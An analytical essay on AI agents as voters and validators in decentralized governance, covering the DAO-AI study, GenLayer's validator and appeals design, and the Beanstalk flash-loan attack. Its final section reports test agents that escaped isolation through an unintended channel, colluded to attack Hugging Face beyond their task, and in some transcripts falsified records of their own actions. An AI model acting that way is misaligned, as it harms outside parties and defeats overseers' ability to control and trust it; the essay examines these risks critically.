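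In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested a single AI voter on 3,383 proposals from eight decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). The voter ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each proposal, it gathered the text, the forum discussion, the running vote count, similar past proposals and market data, then chose the option it considered best for the DAO's long-term growth. Its choices had no effect because the real votes were already over.

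The AI voter chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the human figure is an average over people who voted on different proposals. Averaging the paper's human figures for each type of proposal, given below, over all proposals gives 88%.

| Type of proposal | Number | AI voter chose the winner | Human voters chose the winner |
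|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 99.1% | 94.3% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| More options, calls for a change | 360 | 89.1% | 83.3% |
| More options, no change | 71 | 35.7% | 42.1% |

Most of these votes were easy to predict. In about half of them, the winner had at least 99% of the voting power. In the 156 contested votes, where the winner had 60% or less, the AI voter chose the winner only 54.2% of the time.

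Even that figure is doubtful. In the contested votes, the AI voter's choice averaged 45.3% of the voting power, and the winning option averaged 37.4%. This could not happen if the option with the most voting power always won. Either some of the vote records are incomplete or another rule, such as a minimum turnout, decided some of the results.

### Why matching past votes proves little

The AI voter could see the vote count, though its instructions told it to choose independently. A program could match every result by copying whichever option was ahead when voting closed. Copying does not explain most of the AI voter's score, because it still matched 91.7% of results without the count or the discussion. Approving every proposal might also have scored well, but Capponi and colleagues do not report that comparison.

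A past vote shows what the token holders wanted, which may not have been good for the DAO. If they approved a harmful proposal, the AI voter gets credit for approving it too. In a close vote, the two sides may have had different interests.

The researchers therefore also looked at what happened to token prices after each vote. Depending on the type of proposal, prices rose after 32% to 52% of the AI voter's choices and after 46% to 48% of the actual decisions. They take this as a sign that the AI voter's choices made economic sense, but the evidence is very weak, because a coin toss would give similar rates. The AI voter also agreed with the actual decision in more than 90% of votes, so the two sets of figures describe mostly the same events. The market data covered the three days before and after each vote, so unless the researchers withheld the later prices, the AI voter could have seen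 the price changes they used to judge it.

The study does not test resistance to attack either. The people who wrote the proposals presumably weren't trying to fool an AI voter. If an AI voter controlled real tokens, a dishonest proposer could try different wordings on a copy of the same model until it approved one. The study also used only one AI voter, so it could not measure correlated errors. If many token holders gave their votes to copies of the same model, a text that fooled one copy would probably fool most of them.

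### A network of language-model validators

GenLayer is a blockchain project whose validators use language models to settle questions that ordinary code cannot, such as whether a seller has kept to a contract. According to GenLayer's documentation, one validator, the leader, proposes a result. The others work out the answer themselves and submit encrypted votes, which they reveal later. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the result. Otherwise, a new leader may try or the network may record the question as undetermined.

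Anyone can then appeal for a limited time, but GenLayer's *Appeals Process* requires a deposit. New validators join the original ones and first decide whether to reopen the case. If they reopen it, a new leader proposes a result and the whole group votes on it. Further appeals double the number of validators until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. A person who appeals successfully earns a reward, and one who fails may lose the deposit. The result becomes permanent when the appeal period ends. The published procedure has no step for referring a case to a human.

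A larger panel is more likely to decide as the whole network would. Suppose 80% of the validators would judge a case correctly. A random panel of 5 is then right about 94% of the time, and a panel of 11 about 99%. But if only 40% would judge it correctly, perhaps because the contract contains a misleading phrase, an appeal from a panel of 5 to a panel of 11 lowers the chance of a right answer from 32% to 25%.

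GenLayer bases its design on Condorcet's jury theorem, which it says shows that a group of independent reasoners is more likely to be right than any individual. The theorem does not guarantee that a group will outperform its best member. It also assumes that the members' errors are independent, but language models' errors are often correlated.

The company behind GenLayer also claims that using different models makes a successful attack on the majority much less likely. No independent test of this claim appears to be public. GenLayer chooses validators at random, so an attacker cannot know in advance whom to bribe or hack. Random selection does not help against instructions hidden in a web page that every validator has to read.

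The incentives may also discourage a validator that alone notices a problem from voting against the others, as with the paid auditors in *TRUST*. David Riudor, one of the founders, says in DefiLlama's *A conversation with David Riudor, founding member of GenLayer* that validators earn rewards for accurate decisions and pay penalties for incorrect ones. The network has no answer key, so "accurate" presumably means agreeing with the final result.

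### How far GenLayer has got

GenLayer's roadmap describes three test networks, followed by security audits and then the main network. GenLayer planned to use the second test network to work out, among other things, how to penalise lazy and malicious validators, so the penalties that are supposed to keep validators honest were still undecided at that stage. According to the roadmap, some projects were already using GenLayer's Studio for real work, but the Studio is a centralised simulation of the network, so decisions made there provide no evidence about validators that different parties control.

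GenLayer's application form for its first two test networks accepted only professional validators and asked about their track record and security. This is a sensible precaution against one party entering under many names, but good results might not carry over to a network anyone can join.

The project's main application is Internet Court, a service for disputes between agents. Albert Castellana, who heads the company that developed the blockchain, suggests it for disputes of around $10,000, too small to justify hiring a lawyer. In July 2026, Forbes Hrvatska's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* reported that people were so far using it only in limited ways. For example, a social platform called Collective Memory uses GenLayer to assess disputed images. Cases like these could eventually provide the missing evidence if independent reviewers judged a random sample without seeing the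 network's verdicts.

Another project, Gensyn, relies on repeatable runs instead of a vote. Its network gets identical results from a model on any supported hardware, so anyone can repeat a run and check it. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, the check confirms that the network reached a decision as specified. This rules out a forged result, but if the model misreads the evidence, every repetition will contain the same mistake.

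### How borrowed votes emptied Beanstalk

GenLayer uses tokens for voting and for taking part in juries, so an attacker may be able to buy influence. The attack on Beanstalk, a DAO run by people, shows that this kind of attack can cause serious damage.

Beanstalk issued a digital coin that was meant to keep a stable price. According to Halborn's *Explained*, its emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after 24 hours. In April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals to transfer Beanstalk's assets out of its control. After the waiting period, the attacker took out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* puts the loan at over a billion dollars. In that transaction, the attacker used the loan to obtain voting power, approved the transfer, took the assets and repaid the loan.

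*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement from the developers at Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million in users' assets, excluding Beanstalk's own tokens. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* gives a total loss of about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. The higher figure probably includes Beanstalk's own tokens.

The attacker used borrowed voting power, without forging a vote or breaking the voting software. Beanstalk measured each voter's power at the moment of the vote, so borrowed power counted in full. A higher threshold would only have required a larger loan. If new votes add to the total, an attacker needs twice the existing voting power to reach two-thirds and nine times that existing power to reach 90%.

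The usual defence is to measure voting power at a fixed time before the vote. This stops an attacker who borrows tokens for a single transaction, but not one who buys them early and waits. Delaying the action helps only if someone reads the proposal during the delay and has the authority to stop it. An AI validator might have noticed what the Beanstalk proposals would do, but the borrowed majority would still have outvoted it unless it had a veto or the power to pause the system.

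Auditing did not prevent the attack either. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditor, Omniscia, said the code in use differed from the code it had checked, and that the developers disputed this. Operators of agent committees face a similar problem when a provider updates a model they have already tested.

Borrowed voting power is a risk for any group of agents whose vote weights depend on tokens or deposits. The risk is much smaller for the database panel, because the operator assigns the weights and nobody can borrow a track record. The closest equivalent there would be stealing the specialist's signing key or changing the list of weights during a vote. Locking the list before each proposal would prevent changes during the vote, but a stolen key would still work. The Beanstalk attack is not evidence of how well agents judge proposals,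 because the attacker did not have to persuade anyone.

### Agents that joined an attack together

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

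The attack bears on whether an operator can count agents from one developer as independent members, although the agents did not vote on it. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had already been exchanging messages for at least four hours, over 90% quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. If joining is a fair guide to how they would have voted, a two-thirds quorum among them would have approved the attack.

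That 90% does not apply to agents in general. Many of the agents that found the message board had been looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible, and most of the agents in the test never took part. The agents also gave one another assignments and shared their findings, so the effect of using the same model cannot be separated from the effects of similar tasks and persuasion. One agent considered the activity malicious and decided not to participate, according to a reader who quotes the case in the online discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

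The incident is still a good reason to be cautious about assuming independence. An operator without measurements should probably apply the precaution for copies of one model to all models from the same developer when setting the Byzantine limit. The operator should also test whether the members are isolated, since OpenAI's agents found a channel that nobody had intended them to use.

Individual penalties may deter such agents less than designers expect. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Other agents often recruited those with little left to lose, so the finding doesn't prove that agents will generally sacrifice themselves. But GenLayer's rewards and penalties work only if each validator cares enough about its own result.

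The investigation also shows why voting agents should not be able to falsify the log of votes. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of what an agent had done. The cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

There was so much material that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. These reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One suggested that a deceptive act might be less worrying because the other agents on the message board had approved it, and a validator that reasoned this way would treat a group's agreement as permission.
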